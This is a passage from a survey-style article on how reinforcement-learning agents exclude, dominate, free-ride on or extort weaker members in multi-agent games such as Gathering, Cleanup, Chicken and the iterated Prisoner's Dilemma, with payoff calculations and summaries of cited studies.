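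They then matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones to obtain the payoffs $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. Most settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear favor aggression. Greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets time alone with the apples, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some.

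That reasoning assumes both agents can shoot. A slow agent that seldom lands a hit gains little time alone by fighting back, so its $P$ may be barely better than its $S$. It may learn to stay peaceful while its rival keeps firing. Leibo and colleagues used only equal agents, so this remains a prediction.

More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, also fired more readily, probably because the benefit of removing another agent comes only after the effort of aiming. Even these agents did not learn to fire when apples reappeared faster than one agent could pick them.

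In the worked example, as the shooter becomes less patient, it stops benefiting from removing the slow rival before it stops benefiting from removing the equal one. With $\gamma = 0.99$, removing the slow rival gains the shooter about 2.2 apples, discounted to the moment the shooter starts to aim. With $\gamma = 0.9$, removing the slow rival loses about 0.1, while removing the equal rival still gains about 0.7.

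More recent experiments on scarcity use language-model agents and measure outcomes other than removal. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), each agent repeatedly decides whether to try for a shared resource, without knowing its capacity or how many others want it. The study measures overload, which harms the group as a whole rather than a particular member. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and mixing different models both made dangerous overload more common, though the formation of tribes reduced it.

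*The Energy Society* (2026) hints that scarcity can divide a group by benefiting some of its members, even when no agent attacks another. When the number of jobs on offer fell from 12 to 6 a round, two of the five agents took on more hard jobs than before and handled them more successfully. The smaller pool may have made the valuable jobs easier to spot.

### The skill and the means to exclude

Payoffs alone don't determine what agents learn, because some behaviours are harder to learn than others. Leibo and colleagues compared agents with larger and smaller neural networks in Gathering and in a second game, Wolfpack. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are near.

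Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, because the extra capacity helped them learn whichever behaviour took more skill. In Gathering, an agent can pick apples while almost ignoring the other player, but to remove that player by tagging it, the agent has to track it and aim. Leibo and colleagues report that agents with larger networks tagged more at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler, while hunting together requires each wolf to track the other.

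Network size affected the two games differently, even though their payoff tables ($R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$) were much the same in many settings.

This suggests another way a gap in ability could lead to exclusion. If one agent in a Gathering pair had a large network and the other a small one, perhaps only the first would learn to shoot. Leibo and colleagues compared runs with different networks but didn't pit a strong learner against a weak one, so their results support this only indirectly.

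By the formula above, the threshold share also depends on the rules of the game. If a removal lasts 5 steps instead of 25, the threshold rises from 14% to 44%, and a rival that takes a third of the apples is no longer worth shooting. If aiming takes one step instead of four, the threshold falls to about 4%, and almost any rival is worth shooting. Walls with a single entrance also favor exclusion, because an agent can guard a doorway with little effort. If agents have no beam, or if a hit imposes a fine but leaves the target in place, agents can't free apples by shooting, and a fast agent can rely only on its speed.

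### How large the gap is

The slow picker in the first section took one apple in ten, which is below the 14% threshold. Under the assumptions of the worked example, the fast agent would lose about half an apple each time it stopped to remove the slow picker. A very weak agent is thus fairly safe from the beam, because its rival already collects almost all the apples without removing it.

The agent most at risk of exclusion may be one of middling ability, which takes enough apples to be worth removing but can't reliably hit back. This would be true if the ability to fight declines faster than the ability to pick apples as agents get weaker.

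Zoologists have the best evidence on learners that differ in fighting strength. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, Leimar and Bshary (2022) simulated groups of eight animals that competed in pairs for rank, which determined part of their reproductive success. In each round an animal acted aggressively or submissively. It learned by actor-critic reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy and an estimate of future reward together. When both animals were aggressive, they fought, and the weaker one suffered more. Each animal also got a rough impression of its opponent's strength, and about half of the variation in these impressions reflected real differences in strength.

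The groups formed stable hierarchies, and stronger animals tended to rank higher. Most pairs settled their relative rank in their first contest, so nearly all the fighting came early in the season. Animals of low or intermediate rank lost the most condition and faced the highest risk of death. This somewhat supports the idea that middling members are vulnerable.

Weakness has a larger effect in this model than it would among ordinary learning agents, for two reasons. The animals' learning rates and other traits had evolved over thousands of simulated generations to suit these contests. Aggressive acts were also rewarded directly, whereas a shot in Gathering earns nothing until the shooter collects apples.

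The model also shows how a weak member can end up excluding itself. *Game theory in biology* describes a loser effect, in which a defeat makes an animal more likely to lose to opponents it has never met. In Leimar and Bshary's model, the effect arises because an animal applies what it learned from one opponent to the others, so a weak animal beaten by one rival yields to the rest without a fight. Strong loser effects evolved especially when a large part of reproductive success did not depend on rank, because an animal could then withdraw from the contest and still have offspring. A slow agent that withdrew in an orchard with one patch of trees would have nowhere else to harvest.

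### Ranks without any difference in ability

Rank doesn't require a difference in strength. Rachum and colleagues, whose identical agents played repeated rounds of Chicken, found largely arbitrary pecking orders, and the payoffs explain how these form. With the payoffs given in the previous section, an agent whose opponent plays hawk with probability $h$ can expect

$$\text{hawk: } 5 - 15h, \qquad \text{dove: } -2h.$$

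Dove is the better choice once $h$ exceeds 5/13. If one agent happens to play hawk more often than that, the other learns to give way, which makes hawk even better for the first. A small chance difference early in training thus becomes a fixed relationship. A real difference in ability could have the same effect, but it would favor the same agent in every run.

Only 17 of the 248 different orders contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. The rest ranked all members from top to bottom.

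Once an order exists, the agents enforce it. A subordinate that plays hawk against a dominant agent usually meets hawk, scores 8 points less than if it had given way, and learns not to try again. The dominant agent loses more, scoring $-10$ instead of 5, so a subordinate that kept rebelling might teach it to back down. But an independent learner responds only to its own losses and doesn't reason about what its rival is learning, so the subordinate gives in first. Rachum and colleagues suggest that algorithms that account for other agents' learning might compete for rank in more elaborate ways.

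The orders also outlasted the agents that created them. Rachum and colleagues put some trained agents into new groups with untrained ones and let the newcomers learn. Two experienced agents were enough for the four newcomers to reproduce, among themselves, a median of 80% of the old relationships. So an agent that took over the bottom agent's identity number tended to inherit its rank, even though it was as able as any other.

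Agents that learn to exclude a member because it is slow may keep excluding it after it has been repaired, because their networks respond to its identity. Nobody has tested this with an agent that was slow and then recovered. The habit could fade, because the hierarchies depended on agents recognising their opponents, and because Rachum and colleagues found that the ranks kept changing in preliminary runs with higher learning rates.

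*A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* describes biological models with a similar result. In work by van Doorn and colleagues, identical individuals could settle on an order in which past winners stayed aggressive and past losers backed off, or on a paradoxical one in which the loser of a fight took the higher position.

### Whether the victim can retaliate

In the worked example, an agent's safety depended on the damage it could do in return. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) derives a general condition of this kind for games in which players contribute to a public good. Players in these games can't remove anyone and can punish a defector only by ceasing to contribute, so everyone keeps cooperating only if that threat is strong enough.

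In each round, player $i$ receives an endowment $e_i$ and decides how much of it to give. The game multiplies each player's gift by that player's productivity $r_i$, which lies between 1 and the number of players $n$, and divides the total equally among all $n$. After each round there is another with probability $\delta$. Hauser and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium if and only if, for every player with an endowment,

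$$(n - r_i)\,e_i \;\leq\; \delta \sum_{j \neq i} r_j e_j.$$

If we divide both sides by $n$, the left side is what player $i$ gains now by keeping its endowment, and the right side is what it would lose when the others stop giving. A player with a large endowment gains a lot by keeping it, and loses little when the others stop giving if their endowments are small.

For two players with productivity 1.6 and equal endowments, cooperation is possible when $\delta$ is at least 0.25. If one player holds three quarters of the total endowment, the rich player needs $\delta \geq 0.75$ to cooperate, while the poor player needs only 0.08. If one player holds more than 80%, no value of $\delta$ is high enough. Extreme inequality always makes full cooperation impossible, because the threat fails to restrain the strong player.

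This condition relies on a strategy called Grim, which never gives again after a single defection. Learners make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to end cooperation under Grim. In the simulations by Hauser and colleagues, cooperation lasted only with a more forgiving strategy called Win-Stay Lose-Shift. A player using it gives everything if all players gave the same fraction of their endowments in the previous round, and otherwise gives nothing for one round. This strategy requires a higher $\delta$ than Grim.

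They also had pairs of people play the game online, under five combinations of endowment and productivity. The table shows the lowest $\delta$ at which each strategy works, calculated from their conditions, and what the pairs contributed.

| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest $\delta$, Grim | Lowest $\delta$, Win-Stay Lose-Shift | Share of endowments given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
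| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | none | 49% |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 73% |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none | none | 46% |

Contributions were low only in the two treatments where the forgiving strategy can't sustain cooperation. Under misaligned inequality, the poorer but more productive player contributed 63% of its endowment and ended with 43.5 tokens a round, while the richer player contributed 40% and ended with 79.5. The richer player often contributed the same number of tokens as its partner, a much smaller share of its endowment.

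Pairs created the largest surplus when the more productive player also had the larger endowment. These aligned pairs created a surplus of 55% over their endowments, compared with 43% under full equality, so inequality wasn't harmful in itself. A less able member can have a smaller role without cooperation breaking down, as long as it still has something to withhold.

The subjects were people, and the simulated players learned by comparing their current strategy with random alternatives, a much simpler method than a deep Q-network's. Cooperation among unequals can last when the condition holds, but independent learners won't necessarily find it, because they would first have to learn to make their giving depend on what others did.

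Other research on unequal players has mixed findings on who defects more. Demir and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and report that asymmetry generally lowers cooperation. Several of those studies found that disadvantaged players defected more often, but one found that players with high rewards were especially unlikely to cooperate.

### Whether the group needs the weaker member

Unlike a rival in an orchard, who is only a competitor, the second wolf in Wolfpack raises the first one's reward. Leibo and colleagues found that wolves hunted together more as this bonus grew, and also when a wolf could share in the catch from further away. Some wolves learned to find each other first and then set off together, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it until their partner arrived.

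Waiting for a slow partner takes time that a wolf could spend hunting alone. Suppose a lone hunt takes 20 steps and waiting for the partner stretches it to 30. Waiting is then worthwhile if a joint catch is worth more than 1.5 times a lone one to the wolf that waits. If the partner is so slow that the hunt takes 60 steps, the joint catch has to be worth more than three times as much. Being useful therefore protects a slow agent only up to a certain delay, which depends on the size of the bonus for a joint catch. Cooperative game theory expresses the same idea by comparing how much each possible coalition could earn with and without a given member.

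Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, studied how someone who controls the endowments in a public goods game should divide them. They compared the aim of resilience, meaning that full cooperation survives at the lowest possible $\delta$, with the aim of efficiency, meaning the largest total payoff that full cooperation can sustain at a given $\delta$.

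Efficiency and resilience both favour giving more to productive players, but efficiency calls for at least as much inequality as resilience, and usually more. The most efficient division of endowments can leave the least productive player with nothing, while the most resilient one always gives every player something. With productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1, the most resilient division yields a total of 2.03, and the most efficient one at $\delta = 0.3$ yields 2.17. When Hübner and colleagues let three such players learn by trial and error, the group earned most with endowments of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

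A designer who maximises the group's total can therefore have a reason to exclude the weakest member even when no agent in the group wants to. The gain here was about 7%, but it left less margin for error. In noisier two-player simulations, the best division moved towards the resilient one.

The advice depends on group size. Hübner and colleagues proved that in the most resilient division, the largest endowment is at most $(n-1)/(n - r_{\max})$ times the smallest, where $n$ is the number of players and $r_{\max}$ is the highest productivity. For ten players with productivities of up to 2, this limit is 1.125. Large groups should therefore give weak and strong members almost equal endowments if they want cooperation to survive bad conditions.

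A player with no endowment in this model is also much better off than an agent that loses access to the trees. The rules divide the public good equally, so the player still receives a third of whatever the other two produce, whereas an agent in Gathering or Harvest keeps only what it picks.

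## How do agents exploit a member that stays in the group?

An agent in an orchard can get more apples by removing a rival. Removing the only cleaner in Cleanup soon leaves the agent without apples, because they stop growing when nobody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, so a selfish agent has a reason to keep the cleaner in the group and leave the work to it.

Most experiments on this kind of exploitation use equally able agents, so they show how one member ends up with the work, but not whether it would be the weakest one.

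### Who cleans the river

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six equal agents in Cleanup for 160 million steps and repeated each condition eight times. With independent rewards, the agents cleaned little, so few apples grew. In the run that Radke and colleagues show in detail, one agent cleaned and the other five benefited from its work. The agents could punish one another with a beam but rarely did.

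Agents didn't always take the same role from run to run. They were identical, so chance events early in training presumably determined which one became the cleaner.

Radke and colleagues also divided the six agents into teams whose members shared their rewards equally. This greatly increased the harvest, usually with four agents picking apples and two cleaning. With two teams of three, each team can supply one cleaner. With three teams of two, one team exploited the other two by supplying no cleaner. If every picker collects the same number of apples, each member of that team earns twice as much as anyone else.

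### Starting a joint project and finishing it

A group can fail to produce a shared benefit because nobody starts the work or because everybody stops too soon. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) separates these problems in a game called Allelopathic Harvest, in which 24 agents eat berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. An agent can replant an unripe berry in any colour, but this takes time it could spend eating. Each agent earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

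When all the berries started out the same colour, the agents did not replant any and harvested as much as the game allows. When the five colours started out equally common and all the agents had the same favourite, they replanted only until about 58% of the berries were that colour. More planting would have benefited everyone, but each agent did better by eating while others planted, which is known as the free-rider problem.

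The start-up problem appeared when four equally large groups each had a different favourite colour. An agent's planting was then likely to be wasted because others wanted other colours, and harvests were lowest in this condition. When Köster and colleagues varied the size of the largest group, agents planted almost none of the most common colour until that group passed a threshold.

In a longer run, 11 agents preferred red, and the other 13 belonged to three smaller groups. Each group first planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red. They then helped grow berries worth twice as much to the red group as to themselves. All 24 agents were equally able, but those in the smaller groups were weaker in that they earned less for the same act. They still benefited from faster ripening, so this was an unequal bargain rather than clear exploitation.

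### One worker in a game of equals

A game can treat two players identically and still have stable outcomes in which only one of them works. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study games in which every player receives the same reward $R$ but pays its own cost $c_i$:

$$u_i = R(a_1, \dots, a_N) - c_i(a_i).$$

In their simplest example, two agents each receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. An agent's payoffs are:

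| | Partner works | Partner rests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent rests | 1 | 0 |

An agent does best by resting if the other always works, and by working if the other always rests. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

There is also an equilibrium in which each agent works 60% of the time, but learners easily drift away from it. If one agent happens to work slightly more than that, its partner does better by resting. As the partner rests more, the first agent has more reason to work. The pecking orders in repeated Chicken formed through the same kind of feedback.

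In this example, the worker earns 0.6 whether or not its partner helps, so the partner's free-riding does not leave the worker worse off. It would in a game where a second worker made the job shorter.

We can raise the weaker agent's cost of working to 0.7. If both agents start by working half the time, the stronger one earns 0.1 more by working than by resting, and the weaker one earns 0.2 less. Learning therefore shifts the work towards the stronger agent. But if the weaker agent has already settled into working, it earns 0.3 and would earn nothing by stopping, while its partner earns 1 and has no reason to help. So chance events early in learning can leave the job with the agent that finds it harder. This arrangement is stable unless the weaker agent's cost exceeds 1.

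### Making it risky to rely on a partner

Qu and colleagues measure free-riding by the difference between the costs that two players pay at equilibrium:

$$\delta = \left|\mathbb{E}[c(a_1)] - \mathbb{E}[c(a_2)]\right|.$$

In the example with equal costs, $\delta$ is 0.4 when one agent always works and the other always rests, and 0 when both work equally often.

Their remedy is strategic risk aversion, which makes an agent cautious about what its partner might do. The agent evaluates its strategy $x_i$ as if an adversary could change the partner's strategy from $x_{-i}$ to some other strategy $p$:

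$$U_i^{\tau} = \inf_p \left[ U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i}) \right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far $p$ departs from the partner's actual strategy. A larger $\tau$ lowers the adversary's penalty for departing from that strategy and makes the agent more cautious.

Suppose the partner in the example works 95% of the time. An ordinary agent expects 0.95 from resting and 0.6 from working, so it rests. For a cautious agent with $\tau = 10$, the value of resting falls to about 0.30, because resting earns nothing whenever the partner rests too. The value of working is still 0.6, so this agent works.

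If the partner were certain to work, the adversary could not change the partner's behaviour, because the KL penalty would be infinite. The model therefore also assumes that agents choose somewhat randomly, with the amount of randomness set by a second parameter, $\epsilon$.

For symmetric games with two players, Qu and colleagues proved that no equilibrium has more free-riding than $\delta$ if

$$\tau > \frac{C}{\delta^2},$$

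where the constant $C$ depends on the rewards, the costs and $\epsilon$. Halving the permitted amount of free-riding multiplies the required $\tau$ by four. The theorem assumes that both players face the same costs, so it doesn't cover a fast agent paired with a slow one.

A version of the idea for larger games trains each agent alongside an adversary that plays its partner's role. The adversary tries to lower the agent's reward but is penalized for behaving differently from the real partner. This method was compared with independent proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes each agent's policy in small steps.

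One test used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Both agents receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot, but each loses 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. Under PPO, one agent always learned to avoid moving and let the other do the cooking. (Shared rewards can also produce lazy agents without individual penalties, as the next section explains.) When Qu and colleagues paired agents from different runs, some pairs consisted of two free-riders and did badly. Agents trained with $\tau = 10$ both worked, scored higher and did just as well with new partners. Free-riding persisted at small values of $\tau$ and disappeared at larger ones.

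In Tag, where two chasers pursue a runner, the cautious chasers trained with the method scored slightly lower with their training partners but did better with unfamiliar ones.

Qu and colleagues also had pairs of language models of different sizes debate school mathematics problems. Both models in a pair gave the right answer more often after cautious training than after PPO, with gains of 3% to 19%. The largest gain, from 71.1% to 84.8% of problems, came from a pair with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The experiment measured correct answers but not how the two models divided the effort.

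Strategic risk aversion helps the worker only if the free-rider is trained to have it. A cautious agent that meets an ordinary free-rider has a strong incentive to do the work itself.

### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

An extortioner rewards its partner just enough to keep it cooperating, whereas a free-rider only lets its partner work. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can extort the other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whatever strategy the other uses. An "evolutionary opponent" in that title is any player that can learn and adapt, according to *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012).

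An extortioner forces the players' average scores, $s_X$ for itself and $s_Y$ for its partner, to satisfy

$$s_X - P = \chi\,(s_Y - P),$$

where $P$ is the payoff when both defect and $\chi$ is greater than 1. With $\chi = 3$, the extortioner gains three points above $P$ for every point its partner gains.

With the commonly used payoffs $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 5$ and $P = 1$, the extortioner can enforce $\chi = 3$ by remembering only the previous round:

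| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The partner earns more the more it cooperates, but most of the gain goes to the extortioner:

| How often the partner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
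| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A partner that learns from its own rewards therefore learns to cooperate fully. It then earns 1.91, well below the 3 it would get if both always cooperated. The partner is vulnerable because it adapts to a fixed strategy, so even a fast, well-equipped learner can be exploited this way.

The partner could refuse by always defecting. It would lose 0.91 points a round, but the extortioner would lose 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the extortioner might respond by offering better terms, and an independent learner doesn't reason about that. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies, which can steer an extortioner towards fairness if the extortioner is also learning.

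Extortion also does badly when it spreads. Two players using the strategy above eventually both defect and never cooperate again. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) proves that strategies in this family are not evolutionarily stable and evolve into less coercive ones. But extortion can work against people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, more than half of the extortionate computer players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion beat a generous strategy when the game was long and people knew they were playing a computer.

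### Shaping how a partner learns

Press and Dyson's extortioner follows a fixed rule, whereas an agent that uses opponent shaping learns how its own behaviour changes what its partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained such agents by letting them observe a long series of games during which the partner kept updating its policy. The partner, a "naive" learner, used only the current game to decide how to act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agent kept its partner cooperating early in the series and exploited it towards the end.

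Meulemans and colleagues also used CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which players can fire at each other to freeze them briefly. The shaper taught its naive partner to clean significantly more than the shaper did, and to fire less often. Yet the naive partner earned more than it did against agents trained with older methods, because there was less fighting and the water was cleaner. So an agent can earn less than it would under a fair division of the work and still have no reason to leave.

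*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model of about two billion parameters. The naive learner updated its policy after every 20-round game, while the shaper updated only after five games and also saw a running count of past outcomes.

| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
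| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, the shaper won every time. When two naive learners played each other, one also ended up dominating, but it could be either of them. In Stag Hunt, where the shaper gains most when both cooperate, shaping helped the partner just as much.

The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worse for the partner than extortion. Under Press and Dyson's relation, the extortioner can't earn more than $P$ while its partner earns less, but here the partner earned 0.10 when always defecting would have earned it at least 1. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then slowly stopped. By then, the partner probably defected so rarely that it had little chance to learn that defecting earned more. The shaper eventually exploited partners that started out less cooperative too, but this took longer.

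### When two shapers meet

Shaping can lead to cooperation when both agents can shape each other. Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to extort naive learners, then paired two of the trained agents. Each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more, and both ended up cooperating.

Shapers that trained only with other shapers never escaped mutual defection, while those that trained with a mixture of shapers and naive learners learned to cooperate with one another. The naive learners gave them a reason to stop defecting, since an agent must sometimes reward a partner in order to extort it. The shapers continued to extort the naive learners, the weaker members of the group, even after learning to cooperate with one another.

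An older method called LOLA, in which each agent predicts its partner's next learning steps, has a similar limit. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they predicted only a few steps ahead, but when they predicted many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both earned little.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got agents to cooperate without training separate naive learners. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half against other learning agents and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. They weren't told which kind of opponent they faced, so they had to infer this during the game and adjust.

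This ability to adjust made the agents vulnerable. When Weis and colleagues stopped one agent's training and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When they trained two such extortioners against each other, the pressure each put on the other led them to cooperate. But agents defected if they knew from the start whom they were facing, or if they never played against the fixed strategies.

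These learning agents were equally capable, and only the agent that could no longer train stayed exploited. An agent that can recognise a weaker partner, for example by its speed, may have less reason to treat it as a possible extortioner, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Cooperators that can hit back

A cooperative agent that never retaliates is easy to exploit. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) built one in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. It predicts its partner's response to each action and also values what it would earn in the partner's place. Against a selfish PPO agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 0.7 points a round while the PPO agent averaged 3.7.

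The cooperator was then allowed to switch to a hostile policy. It keeps a running total of how much worse off it is than if its partner had cooperated. When the total passes a threshold, the cooperator acts against its partner's interests for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperating. The two agents' combined reward rose to 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. The cooperator didn't need training beforehand, because it could learn both policies while playing.

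Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite. The PPO partner cleaned more when the cooperator could switch, but the pair earned about 16 points, compared with 18 when the cooperator never switched and 14 for two PPO agents. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs. Freezing a partner also stops it from cleaning, so punishment prevents some of the cleaning it is meant to encourage.

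Morri and colleagues also tried matrix games with unequal payoffs, where pairs of their agents cooperated fully. In those games both agents used the method, so they don't show whether a disadvantaged cooperator could discipline a selfish partner. It would at least need some way to hurt that partner, which a slow agent may lack. (Payments between agents can open another route to exploitation, which a later section covers.)

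### When the strong carry the weak

The stronger member can also be the one exploited. The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that in groups with a common interest, members with small stakes tend to exploit those with large ones. A member with a large stake may gain enough from a shared benefit to provide all of it alone, and the members with small stakes then enjoy it without contributing.

The fast agent picks nine of every ten apples. Suppose that cleaning produces ten more apples and uses energy worth two apples. The fast agent gets nine of the new apples, so it gains seven by cleaning even if nobody helps. The slow agent would get one apple and use energy worth two, so it free-rides while the fast agent cleans.

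Olson's argument is weaker when contributing takes only time, as in Cleanup. Suppose the fast agent picks 0.9 apples a step and the slow one picks 0.1. By cleaning for ten steps, the fast agent gives up nine apples and the slow one gives up one. If cleaning produces $B$ new apples, they receive $0.9B$ and $0.1B$. Both gain from cleaning when $B$ is greater than 10, so the larger stake gives the fast agent no extra reason to do the work unless it also cleans faster.

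The evidence from learning agents is mixed. Köster and colleagues put a group of 16 agents against a group of eight that preferred a different colour of berry, and raised the smaller group's reward for its favourite colour. When that reward was very high, the smaller group shifted the berries towards its own colour, so a larger stake can lead agents to do more of the work of changing the berries' colour.

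They also compared three groups of eight to see whether a group does better when some members care much more than others. Everyone in two of the groups earned 3 points for a favourite berry, while members of the third earned between 2 and 5, with the same average. They expected the third group to do better because the members who cared most might start the planting, but the two uniform groups spread their colour more successfully.

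People with a larger stake don't always sacrifice more either. In experiments by Hauser and colleagues, players who were richer but less productive gave a smaller share of their endowments than their partners did.

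## Does a shared team reward protect the weaker member?

In the earlier worked example, a fast agent gained 2.83 apples by removing a slow rival for 25 steps. If both agents earn a point for every apple that either of them picks, the removal gains the fast agent nothing, because the patch yields 12.5 apples in that time with or without the slow agent. The team may also lose up to 1.33 apples while the fast agent aims.

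A shared reward removes the motive to take from a teammate, but not every motive to exclude one. Perolat and colleagues found that the total harvest rose when agents kept knocking one another out, because the trees had time to recover. A team that shares its rewards could have the same reason to remove a member that strips the trees or blocks the path.

The shared reward is also only a number used in training. If the slow agent needs the apples themselves, a shared score of ten points doesn't give it any more of them.

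In experiments, shared rewards lead agents to work together, but often in very unequal roles, and some agents stop contributing. Almost all of these experiments use equally able agents.

### One pursuer makes the captures

Grupen and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in their chase game, which has three pursuers whose speed drops from 1.2 to 0.4 and a prey that moves at 1.0. Training lasted 125,000 episodes, and the prey followed a fixed rule for moving away from the pursuers. A capture earned 50 points, and each step without one subtracted 0.1. They tested each speed with 100 chases for each of five training runs.

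A pursuer that is faster than the prey can catch it alone. At the prey's speed (1.0) or below, running straight at the prey no longer works, and the success rate of pursuers with individual rewards fell quickly. Pursuers with a shared reward maintained their success rate even at a speed of 0.5.

Under individual reward, one pursuer ended up making all the captures at speeds between about 0.9 and 0.6. The other two never earned a reward for a capture, so nothing reinforced the direct chase they had learned earlier. They gradually lost that skill and could no longer catch the prey at all. These two became weaker members even though all three pursuers had started out equally able and none had attacked another.

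The shared reward avoided this because every pursuer gained 50 points from a capture, whoever made it, so the other two still had a reason to help. But one pursuer made most of the captures, while the other two drove the prey towards it. The pursuers developed these roles during training, without being assigned them.

Whether this is unfair depends on what we count. All three pursuers received the same reward, so the outcome was perfectly equal by the measure from the first section. Grupen and colleagues instead count who made each capture. That is the better measure if the pursuer who makes a capture gains something the shared reward leaves out, such as food or practice at catching prey.

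Grupen and colleagues measure team fairness as the mutual information $I(R;Z)$ between the captures $R$ and the pursuers' identities $Z$. It is zero when a pursuer's identity doesn't help predict its captures, and higher values mean less fairness. To calculate it, they subtract the entropy of the actual split of captures from that of an even split. For three pursuers, an even split has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If one pursuer makes 80% of the captures and the others 10% each, the entropy is 0.92 bits and the measure is 0.66. If one makes them all, the measure is 1.58.

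A low score can also mean that the team failed. A team that never catches anything scores as perfectly fair because its members all do equally badly.

### Making the pursuers interchangeable

To spread the captures, Grupen and colleagues required the team's joint policy $\pi$ to be equivariant:

$$\pi(\sigma \cdot s) = \sigma \cdot \pi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state and $\sigma$ is any reordering of the agents. If two pursuers swap places, they must also swap actions. The simplest way to guarantee this is to give all the pursuers the same network weights.

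Grupen and colleagues prove that such a team is exactly fair. Swapping two pursuers swaps their actions, and if the pursuers are identical, the chase unfolds the same way with the two exchanged. So if every arrangement of starting positions is equally likely, every chase that ends in a capture by the first pursuer has an equally likely counterpart that ends in a capture by the second.

The proof fails if one pursuer is slow. A fast pursuer next to the prey might catch it when a slow one in the same place would not, so swapping them can change the outcome. Grupen and colleagues also classify maximum speed as a trait that may affect an agent's performance, unlike its identity, which should not. Their principle therefore doesn't guarantee a slow pursuer an equal share.

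In the experiments, pursuers with identical networks shared the captures almost evenly. But at pursuer speeds below 0.9, their success fell much faster than it did when the networks could differ. Pursuers with identical networks can still act differently when they are in different places, but none of them can have a permanent role, and slow pursuers need roles to trap the prey.

A softer version lets each pursuer keep its own network and adds a penalty for heading in a different direction from its teammates:

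$$1 - \cos\left(\pi_i(s) - \pi_j(s)\right).$$

The penalty is 0 if two pursuers choose the same heading, 1 if their headings are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, the team avoided a drop in success at speeds down to about 0.7, but was slightly less fair. With $\lambda = 1$, it did worse than with identical networks.

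Fairness reduced captures little or not at all at speeds of 0.8 and above. Below that, captures fell quickly as the penalty grew heavier. Grupen and colleagues conclude that fairness reduces a team's performance more as skill falls. Since the whole team slowed down together, the result doesn't show how equal roles would affect the performance of a fast team with one slow member.

### When unequal roles raise the total

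How much reward a team loses by giving its members equal roles also depends on how the task turns effort into reward. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies teams that divide their effort among several jobs. One formula combines the agents' efforts on a job into a score, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. The paper proves that the curvature of these formulas determines whether a team can gain from having its members behave differently from one another.

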